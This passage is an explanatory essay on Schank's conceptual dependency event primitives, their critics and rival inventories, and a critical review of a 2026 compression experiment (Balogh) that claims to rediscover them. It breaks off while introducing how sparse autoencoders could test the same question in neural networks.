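# Hand-Designed Event Primitives and Learned Neural Representations: Do They Correspond, and How Would One Test It?

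## What event primitives are, and what it would mean for a network to recover them

An event primitive is a basic kind of event, such as a transfer of possession or a change of place, that a theory uses to describe all events. The best-known list of primitives comes from conceptual dependency, a theory of meaning that the artificial intelligence researcher Roger Schank developed in the 1970s for programs that had to understand English. Schank compiled the list by hand, by comparing sentences. Neural networks trained on text are not given such a list, yet they handle sentences about giving, going and telling well, which raises the question of whether training has produced anything inside them that corresponds to the primitives. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators* (Balogh, 2026) reported that a compression algorithm had rediscovered several of Schank's categories, but the algorithm worked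 on symbolic event descriptions and the experiment did not examine a neural network.

### Conceptual dependency in one sentence

People can state the same fact in many ways. Schank argued in *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency* (1975) that memory must therefore hold each meaning in one canonical form, since nobody could keep comparing a new sentence with every differently worded version of it. English words could not be the elements of that form because they are ambiguous and overlap in meaning. For events, Schank instead proposed a small set of primitive ACTs, each with a fixed set of roles. A role is a slot in an event, such as giver, and a filler is what occupies it, such as John.

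Following Schank, Balogh analyses the sentence "John mailed Mary the book" as two primitives at once, ATRANS (the transfer of possession) and PTRANS (the transfer of an object from one place to another).

| Role | ATRANS | PTRANS |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | John | John |
| Object | the book | the book |
| From | John | John's house |
| To | Mary | Mary's house |

An event can also be analyzed by its state difference, meaning the facts it adds to and removes from a description of the world. Before John mails Mary the book, he has it and it is at his house. Afterwards, Mary has it and it is at her house. ATRANS covers the change of possession and PTRANS the change of location. Possession is the change that matters if John hands Mary the book across a table, while only the location changes if he carries it upstairs.

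The number of primitives changed as the theory developed. The title of a 1973 memo by Schank gives the number as fourteen. The 1975 paper has twelve, including a new one called PLAN, for working out the steps to a goal. Lytinen (1992), in *Conceptual Dependency and Its Descendants*, gives the eleven that have become the usual list.

| Primitive | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ATRANS | Possession, ownership or control passes to someone | give, take |
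| PTRANS | An object changes place | go, fly |
| MTRANS | Information passes between or within minds | tell, read, remember |
| MBUILD | Someone forms a new thought from old information | imagine, consider |
| PROPEL | Someone applies physical force to an object | push, kick |
| INGEST | An animal takes something into its body | eat, breathe |
| EXPEL | An animal pushes something out of its body | vomit |
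| MOVE | An animal moves a part of its body | cross one's arms |
| GRASP | Someone takes hold of an object | pick up a book |
| ATTEND | Someone turns a sense organ towards something | look, listen |
| SPEAK | Someone makes a sound | shout |

The theory represents verbs outside the list as combinations of primitives. Buying is two ATRANS events that cause each other, one of money and one of goods. Kicking is a PROPEL whose instrument is a MOVE of the foot. The same English verb can also correspond to different primitives, so "take" is an ATRANS in "take the book" and an INGEST in "take an aspirin". The theory represents feelings with a separate vocabulary of states instead of ACTs, but an ACT can change a person's state. In one of Lytinen's diagrams, Mary tells John that she loves Bill, and as a result John ends up at a low value on a scale of mental states.

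### What the primitives were for

Schank wanted the primitives mainly because they reduced the number of rules a program needed. A program that works from English verbs needs one rule for seeing (whoever sees something then knows it), another for hearing and a third for reading. With MTRANS, which covers all three, it needs only the rule that the information is now probably in the recipient's long-term memory. Similarly, PTRANS lets a program infer that the thing that moved was at the starting point before and is at the destination now, whether the verb is "fly", "drive", "walk" or "fall".

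Schank turned this into a rule for admitting primitives. A proposed ACT enters the inventory only if it brings inferences that no existing ACT supplies, and an ACT is dropped if another already covers its inferences. A primitive in Schank's sense must therefore support inferences as well as group similar verbs. This requirement matters for deciding what a network would need before one could say that it has ATRANS.

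In *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies*, a 1978 comparison of meaning formalisms, Winograd observes that Schank's system draws conclusions from what is typical rather than by strict logic. It has to, because "John mailed Mary the book, but it never arrived" makes sense, and a program that expanded "mailed" into a completed ATRANS would have to retract the conclusion that Mary received the book.

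The rules also did not scale easily. Chuck Rieger's program MEMORY, one of the first built on the theory, applied its inference rules to every sentence with no particular goal, and the number of candidate inferences exploded. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson responded with scripts, which are stored sequences of typical events, such as a visit to a restaurant. Scripts had a practically unlimited vocabulary. In 1992 Lytinen wrote that no one seemed to take seriously the idea that such a small set of primitives covered the conceptual base of all languages, though the practice of designing representations around inferences had survived.

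### Why critics called the list arbitrary and incomplete

Schank conceded part of the complaint from the start. In the 1975 paper, he reports a "general uneasiness" with the set, says that the group "just happened on" it, and predicts that a different set of roughly the same size will emerge. He also admits that "drive" and "dance" have no simple meaning in the system. "Drive", for example, is a PTRANS by means of a PROPEL, plus a script containing ordinary knowledge about driving.

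Yorick Wilks, who had built a rival language-understanding system on 80 primitives, made the charge of incompleteness more sharply at the same 1975 workshop. In *Primitives and Words*, he remarks that if most of an inventory concerns bodily actions such as moving, expelling and ingesting, one may well wonder how it would express "divide", "specify" or "delay". The passage doesn't name Schank, but he is clearly its target. Later work has found redundancy as well as gaps. In *Towards Modeling Conceptual Dependency Primitives with Image Schema Logic*, Macbeth and Gromann wrote some of the physical primitives in a formal logic of space and time and found that MOVE is a special case of PTRANS in which the moving thing is part of a body. In *Novel Primitive Decompositions for Real-World Physical Reasoning*, Zhou, Duah and Macbeth (2022) went further and replaced the primitives with image schemas,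 which are abstract patterns such as containment or movement along a path.

Arbitrariness is the deeper problem, which Winograd explains by contrasting two models of what a primitive is. In chemistry, the elements are a fact of nature, so chemists would all propose the same list. In mathematics, one can often axiomatize the same field in several ways, and a term that is primitive in one system may be defined in another. People who argue about semantic primitives tend to present them as if they were like chemical elements, even though choosing them is more like choosing axioms. Winograd adds that researchers in artificial intelligence picked their primitives by intuition, declared that the system as a whole worked, and seldom checked how an alternative set would have performed. The linguists Dresher and Hornstein (1976) were harsher, arguing in *On some supposed contributions of artificial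 intelligence to the scientific study* that such research, including Schank's, explained nothing about language.

Wilks fully accepted the mathematical picture. On this view, a set of primitives is a small natural language, and writing its words in capitals does not make them anything deeper. Looking for the correct primitives makes no more sense than looking for the correct vocabulary of English, but one can ask whether computations that use the set succeed. *Semantic primitives* (Spärck Jones, 2007) recounts a comparison Wilks later endorsed, between primitives and English pound notes, which promise payment and can be exchanged for other things but not for gold.

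Wilks also doubted that psychology could settle the matter. Experiments had shown that people remember the gist of a sentence and forget its wording, which Schank took as evidence for a canonical form. Wilks replied that the result would also hold if meaning in the head consisted of, say, binary numbers. Likewise, if a network responds similarly to "John gave Mary the book" and "Mary received the book from John", that is evidence that it abstracts from wording, but it doesn't show what form the resulting representation takes.

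If event primitives are like chemical elements, a network that learns about events well enough should recover them, and failure to find them would be evidence against either the network or the list of primitives. If they are like a mathematical basis, a network might use any of several workable sets, so the absence of ATRANS would be little evidence of how well it represents events.

### Rival inventories

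There are many other bases to choose from. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka proposed about 65 semantic primes, among them KNOW, WANT and HAPPEN, as meanings that every human language can express. The linguists David Dowty and Ray Jackendoff used templates built mostly from a few abstract functions. "Kill" becomes, roughly, X CAUSE (Y BECOME dead), and "open" and "melt" have the same structure with a different end state. Jackendoff's *A System of Semantic Primitives* (1975) was presented at the same workshop as Schank's paper. In Jackendoff's scheme, a function GO covers every sort of change, so a book that changes hands and a book that changes shelves both "go", one in the field of possession and the other in the field of space. ATRANS and PTRANS are then two uses of one primitive. Dowty later replaced the single role of agent with a bundle of properties, such as acting on purpose and causing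 a change, and a participant can have more or fewer of them. The philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verb phrases by how they unfold in time, into states ("know"), activities ("run"), accomplishments ("build a house") and achievements ("arrive"). A network could separate Vendler's four classes perfectly and have nothing that corresponds to possession, because the classes ignore what changes.

VerbNet and FrameNet are two large, widely used databases. VerbNet groups English verbs into classes, such as *send-11.1* (2018), by the sentence patterns they share. FrameNet groups them by frame, which *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes as a set of concepts that make sense only together. Cooking, for example, involves the food, the cook, the container and the source of heat.

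VerbNet and FrameNet analyse "mail" differently. VerbNet puts it in a subclass with "send", "ship", "smuggle" and "wire", and analyses the pattern "Nora sent me the book" as caused motion, in which the Agent causes the Theme to move towards a Destination and the Theme ends up there. The person who gets the book is the Destination, just as London would be, and the analysis has no predicate for possession. FrameNet's Sending frame, which Framester's *Sending* reproduces, separates the Recipient from the Goal because a sentence can have both, as in "I sent the manuscript to England to Bill." A third resource, PropBank, links the verb to two frames, Sending and Contacting, in its entry on the University of Colorado's *Predicate* page for "mail". Mailing someone can be a way of getting in touch as well as of moving an object.

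Whether "mail" involves an ATRANS depends partly on what one means by possession. In the English Constructicon's entry for the *Cause_motion "V n n" construction*, the pattern in "We'll mail you a questionnaire", the recipient ends up in control of the object but only sometimes owns it. Schank's ATRANS includes control, so "mail" can be analyzed as ATRANS plus PTRANS. VerbNet analyzes it differently. Both are choices, and they lead to different predictions about what a network represents. On Schank's scheme, the representation of "John mailed Mary the book" should share something with "John gave Mary the book" and something else with "John carried the book upstairs". On VerbNet's, it need share only the motion. A claim that a network has recovered event primitives is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose primitives they are and what the closest rival scheme would have predicted.

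### What there is to find inside a network

A language model splits its input into words or pieces of words and passes them through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, every layer computes a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the activation. Each position in the vector is a unit, which researchers often call a neuron. The units have no labels, and training rewards the network only for its output, usually its prediction of the next word.

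In the simplest arrangement, each concept would have its own unit, such as one that is active for transfers of possession and inactive otherwise. Networks mostly use distributed representations instead, in which each item is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many items. This increases capacity, since ten on-off units can represent only ten things at one unit each but have 1,024 possible patterns. It also makes the network harder to interpret, because the activity of any one unit may mean very little by itself.

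Researchers commonly use two tools to look for such codes. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A researcher collects activations for a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence as ATRANS or not, trains the probe on most of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. The researcher chooses the category in advance, so the probe tests only whether the activations contain enough information to distinguish that category.

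A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry, called a latent, is active on some inputs and inactive on the rest. Researchers specify no categories in advance, and work out what a latent might represent afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. A latent that was active on sentences about giving, selling and stealing, and on little else, would be interesting because no one had supplied possession as a category.

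### Three senses of "recover"

The claim that a network has recovered a category can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the weakest sense, a network recovers an event category if the category is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the network's activations. Decodability shows that the activations contain information about the category, but it doesn't imply that the network groups events this way or uses the grouping.

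A unit-level match is a stricter standard. It requires a unit or latent, or a small group of them, that is active on most events in one category of an inventory and on few others. The units or latents must be found without labels, before anyone compares them with the inventory, because with thousands to choose from, someone looking for ATRANS will usually find something that resembles it.

Causal use is the strongest sense of recovery. Changing the network's representation of a category should change its behaviour as the category predicts. Suppose an experimenter alters the activations for "John showed Mary the book" so that they represent a transfer of possession. The network should then answer "Mary" when asked who has the book, and should still answer sensibly about the book's colour. Of the three senses, this is closest to Schank's own test, under which a primitive exists to support inferences.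 A category can affect behaviour as a pattern across hundreds of units, none of which would be interpretable alone, so causal use does not require a match with individual units.

A hypothetical example shows how much these senses can differ. A small network reads one-sentence stories and answers the question "Who has the book now?" The stories it has read contain forty verbs, and twenty of them are verbs of transfer, such as "give", "sell" and "steal". In one layer, 300 units encode which verb appears, and each verb has its own arbitrary pattern across them. The pattern for "give" is no closer to the pattern for "sell" than to the pattern for "sneeze".

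A researcher trains a probe on this layer to tell transfer verbs from the others, and it reaches 99 per cent accuracy on new sentences, so ATRANS is decodable. But forty arbitrary patterns in a 300-dimensional space lie so far apart that a linear classifier can split them in any way, and a probe for verbs with an even number of letters would do as well.

The search finds no single unit that matches ATRANS. The best candidate is active on nine of the twenty transfer verbs and seven of the other twenty. A sparse autoencoder finds forty latents, one for each verb, and none for transfer. One could group the twenty latents for transfer verbs and call the group ATRANS, but only someone who already had the category in mind would know which twenty to pick.

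Then the researcher shifts the activations for "sneeze" along the direction that the probe uses until the probe classifies the verb as a transfer. The network's answers don't change, because it computes them from a second copy of the verb elsewhere, using forty separate rules, one per verb, with nothing in common. After "give", for example, the answer is the person who comes second in the sentence, and after "steal" it is the person who comes first. Schank's primitives were supposed to make such verb-by-verb rules unnecessary. When the researcher tries a forty-first verb, "bequeath", the probe does no better than chance and the network has no rule to apply.

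## Compressing symbolic event descriptions: the wake-sleep experiment

A collection of events takes less space to describe if different verbs share rules than if every verb has its own. Balogh's experiment of March 2026 uses this saving to search for event primitives. The candidates are operators, reusable rules that turn a description of the world before an event into one of the world after it, and the search keeps those that make the whole collection shorter to describe. This applies the principle of minimum description length (MDL), under which the best account is the one that takes the fewest bits to state, counting both the codebook (here, the library of operators) and the data encoded with it.

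The experiment does not use neural activations, but the paper suggests later work on Baby Dragon Hatchling, a network architecture in which connections strengthen during use. Balogh predicts that units related to possession should become active together whenever such a network processes giving, buying or stealing, but does not test this.

### How the algorithm builds operators

Balogh describes the world as a set of triples, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value. Before John gives Mary the book, the description contains (John, has, book). Afterwards, it contains (Mary, has, book) instead. The algorithm receives the two descriptions but not the verb.

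It starts with four seed operators that work with any relation. SET adds a triple, UNSET removes one, CHANGE replaces the value in one, and MOVE_PROP moves a property from one entity to another. John's gift is a MOVE_PROP with four slots: the relation ("has"), the object (the book), the source (John) and the destination (Mary).

The algorithm then alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, it looks for the lowest-cost sequence of up to three operators that turns each "before" into its "after". It uses beam search, which extends many partial solutions at once and keeps only the best 30 at each step.

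In the sleep phase, the algorithm proposes new operators by specialisation and composition. Specialisation fixes the relation inside an existing operator, so if MOVE_PROP often occurs with "has", the algorithm proposes MOVE_PROP_has, which has one fewer slot to fill. Composition joins two operators that often occur in the same event. For example, it can combine a change of possession and a change of location into a single operator for mailing. By default, the algorithm considers only patterns that occur at least ten times. When no proposal shortens the description, a pruning step removes the operators that add more to its length than they save.

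A proposal succeeds if its savings are positive:

savings = uses × (old cost per use − new cost per use) − cost of storing the operator

In the simpler of Balogh's two cost schemes, each use of an operator takes one unit for its name and one for each slot. A transfer of possession therefore takes five units with MOVE_PROP and four with MOVE_PROP_has. Storing MOVE_PROP_has in the library takes five units. The net saving for *n* transfers is *n* × (5 − 4) − 5, or *n* − 5, so the operator first yields a saving at the sixth transfer, and a hundred transfers save 95 units.

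### What Balogh took from DreamCoder

Balogh modelled the procedure on the program-writing system described in *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021). The system starts with a basic programming language and a set of problems, each defined by a few examples of input and output. In its wake phase, it searches for programs that solve these problems. It then has two sleep phases. In one, it adds reusable functions to its library. In the other, it trains a neural network to guide the search, using both solved problems and "dreams", which are random programs built from the library.

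DreamCoder can find functions that aren't written out in its data, because it also considers equivalent versions of a program. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. As first written, they share hardly any meaningful parts. DreamCoder compactly represents about 10<sup>14</sup> rewritings of them, and one reveals a shared function, which programmers call "map", that applies any given operation to each item in a list.

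DreamCoder started with recursion and a few primitives from the 1959 programming language Lisp. It solved twenty introductory programming tasks in about five days on 64 processors, and rebuilt "map" and other standard tools in the process. An earlier system with a simpler method of library learning produced more functions, but they were less general, and it couldn't solve the harder tasks. Given numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, DreamCoder learned vector operations such as the inner product. It solved 93.3 per cent of the set in the best of five runs and 84.3 per cent on average.

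Balogh's algorithm keeps DreamCoder's alternation of phases and preference for short descriptions, but it has no neural network, no dreams and no rewriting. It can fix a relation that already occurs in the data, or join operators that already occur together. The relation "has", for example, was in Balogh's triples from the start, whereas "map" was not visible in the programs that DreamCoder began with. A comment in Balogh's pseudocode compares the algorithm to byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabularies of many language models by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols. The search is therefore easy. The main run took 165 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the library came out the same whether the beam held five candidates or fifty.

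### Results on synthetic events

Balogh first generated events from templates, filling the slots at random from 24 people, 20 objects, 16 locations and 16 items of information. Each template came with the categories it should produce, such as ATRANS for giving, PTRANS for walking, and both for mailing. On 500 events from 14 templates, the library grew to 24 operators and pruning cut it to 14. The description shrank by 25 per cent, from 3,099 units with the seeds alone to 2,334.

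Three of the operators, MOVE_PROP_has, CHANGE_location and SET_knows, correspond respectively to ATRANS, PTRANS and MTRANS (the transfer of information). All three appeared in the first round and in every variation of the settings Balogh tried, even with only 50 events. The algorithm also built a compound of MOVE_PROP_has and CHANGE_location for mailing, a compound of two transfers for trading, and an operator for changes of feeling.

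The paper counts INGEST as a fourth recovered primitive, based on an operator called SET_consumed, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other three. Pruning removed SET_consumed from the 500-event library. The operator survived in a run on 2,000 events, which Balogh attributes to its higher frequency there, but that run did not include pruning.

Whether the discovered library describes events more compactly than Schank's own primitives depends on the scoring. In the simple scheme, the discovered library gives a description 4 per cent longer than a hand-coded version of Schank's list, which could explain only 81 per cent of the events. Balogh then rescored everything in bits, with shorter codes for frequent operators, and the discovered library needed 27.6 bits per event against 30.1 for Schank's list.

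Balogh describes the hand-coded version as containing seven of Schank's eleven primitives. But one of the seven is a variant of PTRANS, and ATTEND is listed as neither included nor omitted, so the version contains six of the eleven. The paper concludes that the best inventory has about eleven operators rather than seven, but seven is the size of Balogh's partial implementation, and Schank's usual list already had eleven.

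One control run shows that the main run did not produce the "compression-optimal" inventory described in the paper's discussion. When the algorithm started with only SET and UNSET, it reached 26.4 bits per event, compared with 27.4 when it started with all four seeds. Balogh finds this encouraging because less prior knowledge was enough. But the four seeds include SET and UNSET, so a shorter description was also available to the main run, and its step-by-step search missed it.

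The same run also undermines the argument that ATRANS emerges because it cannot be broken down further. When the only seeds are SET and UNSET, an operator that transfers possession must combine the two. Whether an operator is atomic therefore depends on the seeds, as one would expect from Winograd's comparison of primitives with axioms.

### Results on everyday events

Synthetic data made from Schank-like templates would almost certainly suit Schank-like operators, so Balogh turned to two collections of common-sense knowledge. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) contains 877,000 short statements about some 24,000 everyday events. Online workers read an event such as "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" and wrote inferences of nine types, such as what X probably needed beforehand and how Y would feel. For *GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020), workers explained sentences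 from children's stories along ten dimensions, including the emotions, locations and possessions involved.

Balogh sampled 2,000 events from each collection and wrote an adapter that turns the workers' phrases into triples by matching text patterns. The results below are in bits per event, so lower is better. Coverage is the share of events that the hand-coded version of Schank's list could explain.

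| Data | Four seeds | Schank's list | Discovered library | Coverage of Schank's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (500 events) | 30.9 | 30.1 | 27.6 | 81% |
| ATOMIC (2,000) | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 9.9% |
| GLUCOSE (2,000) | 33.6 | 38.9 | 32.2 | 31.3% |
| ATOMIC, held out (400) | 29.7 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 10.2% |

On ATOMIC, the most frequent operators were CHANGE_wants (20 per cent of uses), CHANGE_feels (18 per cent) and CHANGE_is (18 per cent). Changes in possession made up 8 per cent, changes in knowledge 1 per cent and changes in location less than 1 per cent. On GLUCOSE, a general CHANGE_status made up 55.8 per cent, followed by changes in possession (20.2 per cent), feelings (11.4 per cent), location (7.6 per cent) and knowledge (3.4 per cent). Balogh concludes that Schank was right that events break down into a few reusable primitives, but that he left out the mental and emotional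 ones that dominate everyday life.

Measured in bits, the discovered library shortens the synthetic data by 11 per cent, but GLUCOSE by only 4 per cent and ATOMIC by 2 per cent. Balogh reports the advantage over the seeds on ATOMIC as a Bayes factor of 2<sup>1,380</sup>, which is "decisive" on the usual scale but amounts to 0.7 bits per event across 2,000 events.

### Where "wants", "feels" and "is" come from

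The adapter supplies the words that reappear in the names of the top operators. It assigns a fixed relation to each of ATOMIC's inference types. For example, anything a worker wrote about what X would want next becomes a triple with "wants" as its relation.

| Relation written by the adapter | Main ATOMIC question behind it | Events out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| wants | What do X or others want to do next? | 405 |
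| feels | How do X or others feel about it? | 357 |
| is | How would one describe X? | 355 |
| needs | What did X need beforehand? | 193 |
| intends | Why did X do it? | 132 |

These five relations account for 72 per cent of the events. Their frequencies follow the make-up of ATOMIC quite closely. Sap and colleagues report that 16 per cent of their statements describe a person's character, 24 per cent concern intentions and emotional reactions, and 59 per cent concern other events. In Balogh's results, "is" accounts for 18 per cent, "feels" and "intends" together for 24 per cent, and everything else for 58 per cent. Mental operators are therefore prominent mostly because of which questions the workers answered, so their frequency is poor evidence of how often such changes occur in everyday life.

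Several of these relations don't describe changes. Sap and colleagues call the character descriptions "stative", and needs and intentions come before the event. "Is", "needs" and "intends" make up 680 of the 2,000 events, about a third. ATOMIC groups "wants" with events rather than mental states because workers used it for voluntary next actions. One of the examples for making someone's coffee is that X adds cream and sugar, which the adapter turns into a change in X's desires.

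GLUCOSE works in much the same way. Balogh used four of its ten dimensions, two as causes and two as effects. Mostafazadeh and colleagues define the two causes as an event that causes or enables the one in the sentence and an emotion or drive that motivates it, and the two effects as an emotion and a change of location that it produces. For the motivating emotion, workers had to choose the verb from "feel", "want" and "like". The shares of the discovered operators match, to the decimal, the shares of the change types that the adapter had assigned before the algorithm ran.

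The coverage figures for Schank's list come from the same labels. Each is the proportion of events that the adapter labelled with one of three discovered operators: gaining something, knowing something or changing location. On ATOMIC, these account for 160, 23 and 15 events, a total of 198, or exactly 9.9 per cent of 2,000. On GLUCOSE, they total 626 events, or exactly 31.3 per cent.

It also measures the coverage of only part of Schank's theory, which treats feelings as states, not actions. *Primitive Concepts Underlying Verbs of Thought* (Schank, Goldman and colleagues, 1972) explains why with the sentence "John hurt Mary". In its analysis, John does some unknown thing, and "hurt" describes Mary's resulting state. Changes of feeling are missing from the list of actions for the same reason, so a fair test would have included the states.

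The match with ATRANS also becomes weaker on real data. In the synthetic library, possession moves from one person to another, while knowledge is only added, since the person who tells something still knows it. Balogh calls this contrast perhaps the most interesting finding, though Schank and colleagues had already noted in 1972 that information remains with its source after an MTRANS. But on ATOMIC and GLUCOSE, the possession operator is SET_has, which adds a possession and takes nothing from anyone. It has the same form as SET_knows, so only the word "has" identifies it as a transfer.

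### Does MDL filter out spurious operators?

Balogh anticipates part of this objection, conceding that one might call specialising CHANGE by relation merely a "GROUP BY", the database command that sorts rows by the value in one column, and say that such a command could produce any number of meaningless operators. Balogh replies that MDL is a principled filter because it keeps an operator only if the operator saves more bits than it takes to store, and most candidates fail this test.

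The filter removes rare patterns, and it is useful for compounds, where two operators may have occurred together by chance. It rejects few specialisations and in practice only sets a minimum count for them, because fixing the relation always saves the slot that would have held it, whatever the relation means. The savings for a transfer were *n* − 5, and the algorithm considers only patterns with at least ten occurrences, so any relation that occurs with MOVE_PROP often enough to be considered will also pass the filter.

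The results support this. Every relation Balogh lists for the ATOMIC adapter ended up in an operator. Even UNSET_has, which represents losing something, remained, with seven uses in 2,000 events. Pruning removed ten operators from the synthetic library, but the paper describes these as unused, which does not mean they were meaningless.

Suppose someone changed each "has" in the data to "has-1" or "has-2" by tossing a coin. If both were frequent enough, the algorithm would store an operator for each, and both operators would pass the filter. The description would be longer than before, but the algorithm has no step that merges two relations, so it could not detect that the two are the same. MDL compares only the candidates it receives, so it can't correct the vocabulary they are written in.

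### Held-out events and transfer between collections

A library that captured real structure should also shorten the description of events the algorithm was not trained on. Balogh trained on 1,600 ATOMIC events and tested on the other 400. The discovered library explained all 400, a result Balogh emphasises, but this was guaranteed because the library still contains the four seeds, which can explain any change.

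The code lengths are less favourable to the discovered library. It beats the seeds by 0.7 bits per event on the training events (34.2 against 34.9), but by only 0.1 on the held-out events (29.6 against 29.7). Some of the drop may be an artefact, if the test score includes the library's own code length and spreads it over fewer events. Schank's list scores 27.6 on the held-out events, two bits better than the discovered library, even though it explains only a tenth of them. Apparently, writing out an unexplained event in full took few bits here. On GLUCOSE it takes so many that Schank's list does far worse than the seeds. Because the ranking depends so much on how unexplained events are scored, it is weak evidence about the primitives.

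Balogh's strongest claim is that the operators are universal, because a library learned from one collection explains all the events in the other with less than one extra bit per event. Encoding ATOMIC takes 35.7 bits per event with the GLUCOSE library and 35.0 with ATOMIC's own, a difference of only 0.7. But it also takes 35.7 bits with the seeds alone, so none of the 0.7-bit gain from learning transferred. Some of the gain did transfer from ATOMIC to GLUCOSE. Encoding GLUCOSE takes 33.6 bits per event with the seeds, 33.1 with the ATOMIC library and 32.2 with GLUCOSE's own, so a little over a third of the gain carried over.

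Balogh treats ATOMIC and GLUCOSE as independent because their annotation schemes and subject matter differ. Mostafazadeh and colleagues, however, describe GLUCOSE's knowledge model as a superset of ATOMIC's, designed to include all nine ATOMIC categories. ATOMIC also took some of its events from the collection of short stories that GLUCOSE annotates. The individual statements do differ, since by a generous measure at most 7.8 per cent of GLUCOSE's rules on any dimension had a counterpart in ATOMIC. But Balogh converted both collections into the same kind of triples, with the same words for feeling, having, knowing and location, so it is not surprising that those words appear in both libraries.

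Research on automated theorem proving has had a similar problem. Lego-Prover, a system that builds a growing library of lemmas, seemed to benefit from reusing them. According to *DreamProver* (2026), a later analysis that controlled for compute found no clear evidence of effective reuse or better performance. The equivalent control for Balogh's transfer experiment is the seed library, which the paper's transfer table omits.

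### Being told and working it out

The algorithm cannot recover some of the distinctions in Schank's list, however well it compresses. For example, "John told Mary who the murderer is" is an MTRANS, while "Mary figured out who the murderer is" is an MBUILD, the primitive for forming a new thought, which Schank illustrates with almost the same sentence. In both cases, the state difference is that Mary doesn't know who the murderer is before the event and does afterwards. An algorithm that is given only the added fact, (Mary, knows, murderer's identity), cannot tell the two events apart.

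Balogh's synthetic data included this contrast, with telling and teaching labelled MTRANS and discovering and realising labelled MBUILD. The discovered library has a single operator for gaining knowledge, SET_knows, which Balogh matches to MTRANS. No operator in the list corresponds to MBUILD, and Balogh does not count this as a failure.

The rest of the "before" description does not help the algorithm tell whether John told Mary or she worked it out for herself, because somebody else already knows in both cases, whether that is John or only the murderer. Adding a triple to record that Mary heard it from John would let the algorithm separate the two cases easily, but the distinction would again come from whoever designed the triples.

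Schank and colleagues had considered using MTRANS for both, but decided against it. An MTRANS describes, in their words, "the flow of the stream, not the confluence of two streams". The difference affects what one can infer. If Mary worked out the answer, she must have had some relevant facts beforehand, and one can question whether they support her conclusion. If John told her the answer, she may have had none. For Schank, differences of this kind justify a primitive, and a representation that keeps only the outcome loses them.

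The actor is lost in the same way. Possession changes identically whether John gives Mary the book or she steals it from him. Schank's ATRANS requires an actor, which is how his theory distinguishes "give" from "take". MOVE_PROP_has has slots only for the object, the source and the destination, so Balogh's description of it as "functionally identical" to ATRANS is too strong. Actions that leave no lasting change, such as looking at a painting or making a noise, are even harder to capture because they may not add or remove any triples. Balogh acknowledges that finding PROPEL, GRASP, SPEAK or ATTEND might require richer descriptions of the world.

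### Renaming and merging the relations

The experiment shows that, once someone has decided to describe events by who has what, where things are and who knows what, operators much like ATRANS, PTRANS and MTRANS are an economical way to encode simple events. It also shows that an algorithm can recover a compound such as mailing from two changes that regularly occur together, at least where the templates put them together. The everyday data could not test this because the operator counts on ATOMIC and on GLUCOSE add up to exactly 2,000, one for each event, so there were no combinations to find.

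Balogh goes further and suggests that compression reveals the vocabulary of a mental programming language. Even a much better compression experiment would not settle whether it does. According to *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), researchers found in 2020 that library learning in the style of DreamCoder only partly explains which abstractions people reuse. To match people's behaviour, the researchers had to add other biases, such as a preference for efficient movements.

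Two changes to the data would show how much the algorithm discovers for itself. The simpler change is to rename the relations, so that "has", "location" and "knows" become R1, R2 and R3. Since the algorithm treats the names as arbitrary symbols, it would produce the same library and compress the data by the same amount. A judge who didn't know which name each label replaced would then try to match the operators to Schank's list. On the synthetic data, MOVE_PROP_R1 might still be recognisable, because something leaves one person and arrives at another. On ATOMIC, eight of the operators would be a CHANGE of some numbered relation, and the judge would have to work out from the fillers alone which one was about feelings.

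Merging the relations is a harder test. Suppose possession and location shared a single relation, "at", so that the book is first at John and then at Mary, or first at the office and then at the library. This resembles Jackendoff's scheme, in which one function covers both kinds of change. Balogh's algorithm would find one operator, CHANGE_at, and lose the distinction between ATRANS and PTRANS, because it can specialise an operator only by its relation.

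Operators could also specialise by the type of filler. Balogh's pools contain 24 people and 16 locations. With a single operator, the source and destination each have 40 possible values, so specifying both takes 2 × log<sub>2</sub> 40, or about 10.6 bits. With separate operators, it takes 9.2 bits for people and 8 for places. If both kinds of event are equally common, indicating which operator applies takes one more bit, for an average of about 9.6. Separate operators therefore save roughly one bit per event, and over a few hundred events the savings should easily exceed the bits needed to store the extra operator. Compression could then recover the difference between a change of possession and a change of location without anyone labelling it.

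Even this version would need someone to sort the fillers into people and places first. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) automates an earlier step. Its system, TheoryCoder-2, writes small programs that inspect the raw state of a game-like environment and decide whether a given relation holds. Human designers did this job for its predecessor. Everyday events would also be less tidy than the templates. People donate books to museums and leave parcels with neighbours, so the source and destination are often of different types, and each such event reduces the saving from having two separate operators.

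## Compressing neural activations: which units come out

Balogh's algorithm could find an operator for possession because the relation "has" was already in its data. A network's activations are only numbers, so if compressing them produced a unit for transfers of possession, nobody could object that the notation already contained the category. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of latents without labels. But an SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation for every token, including commas, so it learns latents for events only if they help with reconstruction.

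### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of latent values *f*, and the decoder turns that list into an approximation *x̂* of the original activation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as follows:

f = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b<sub>dec</sub>

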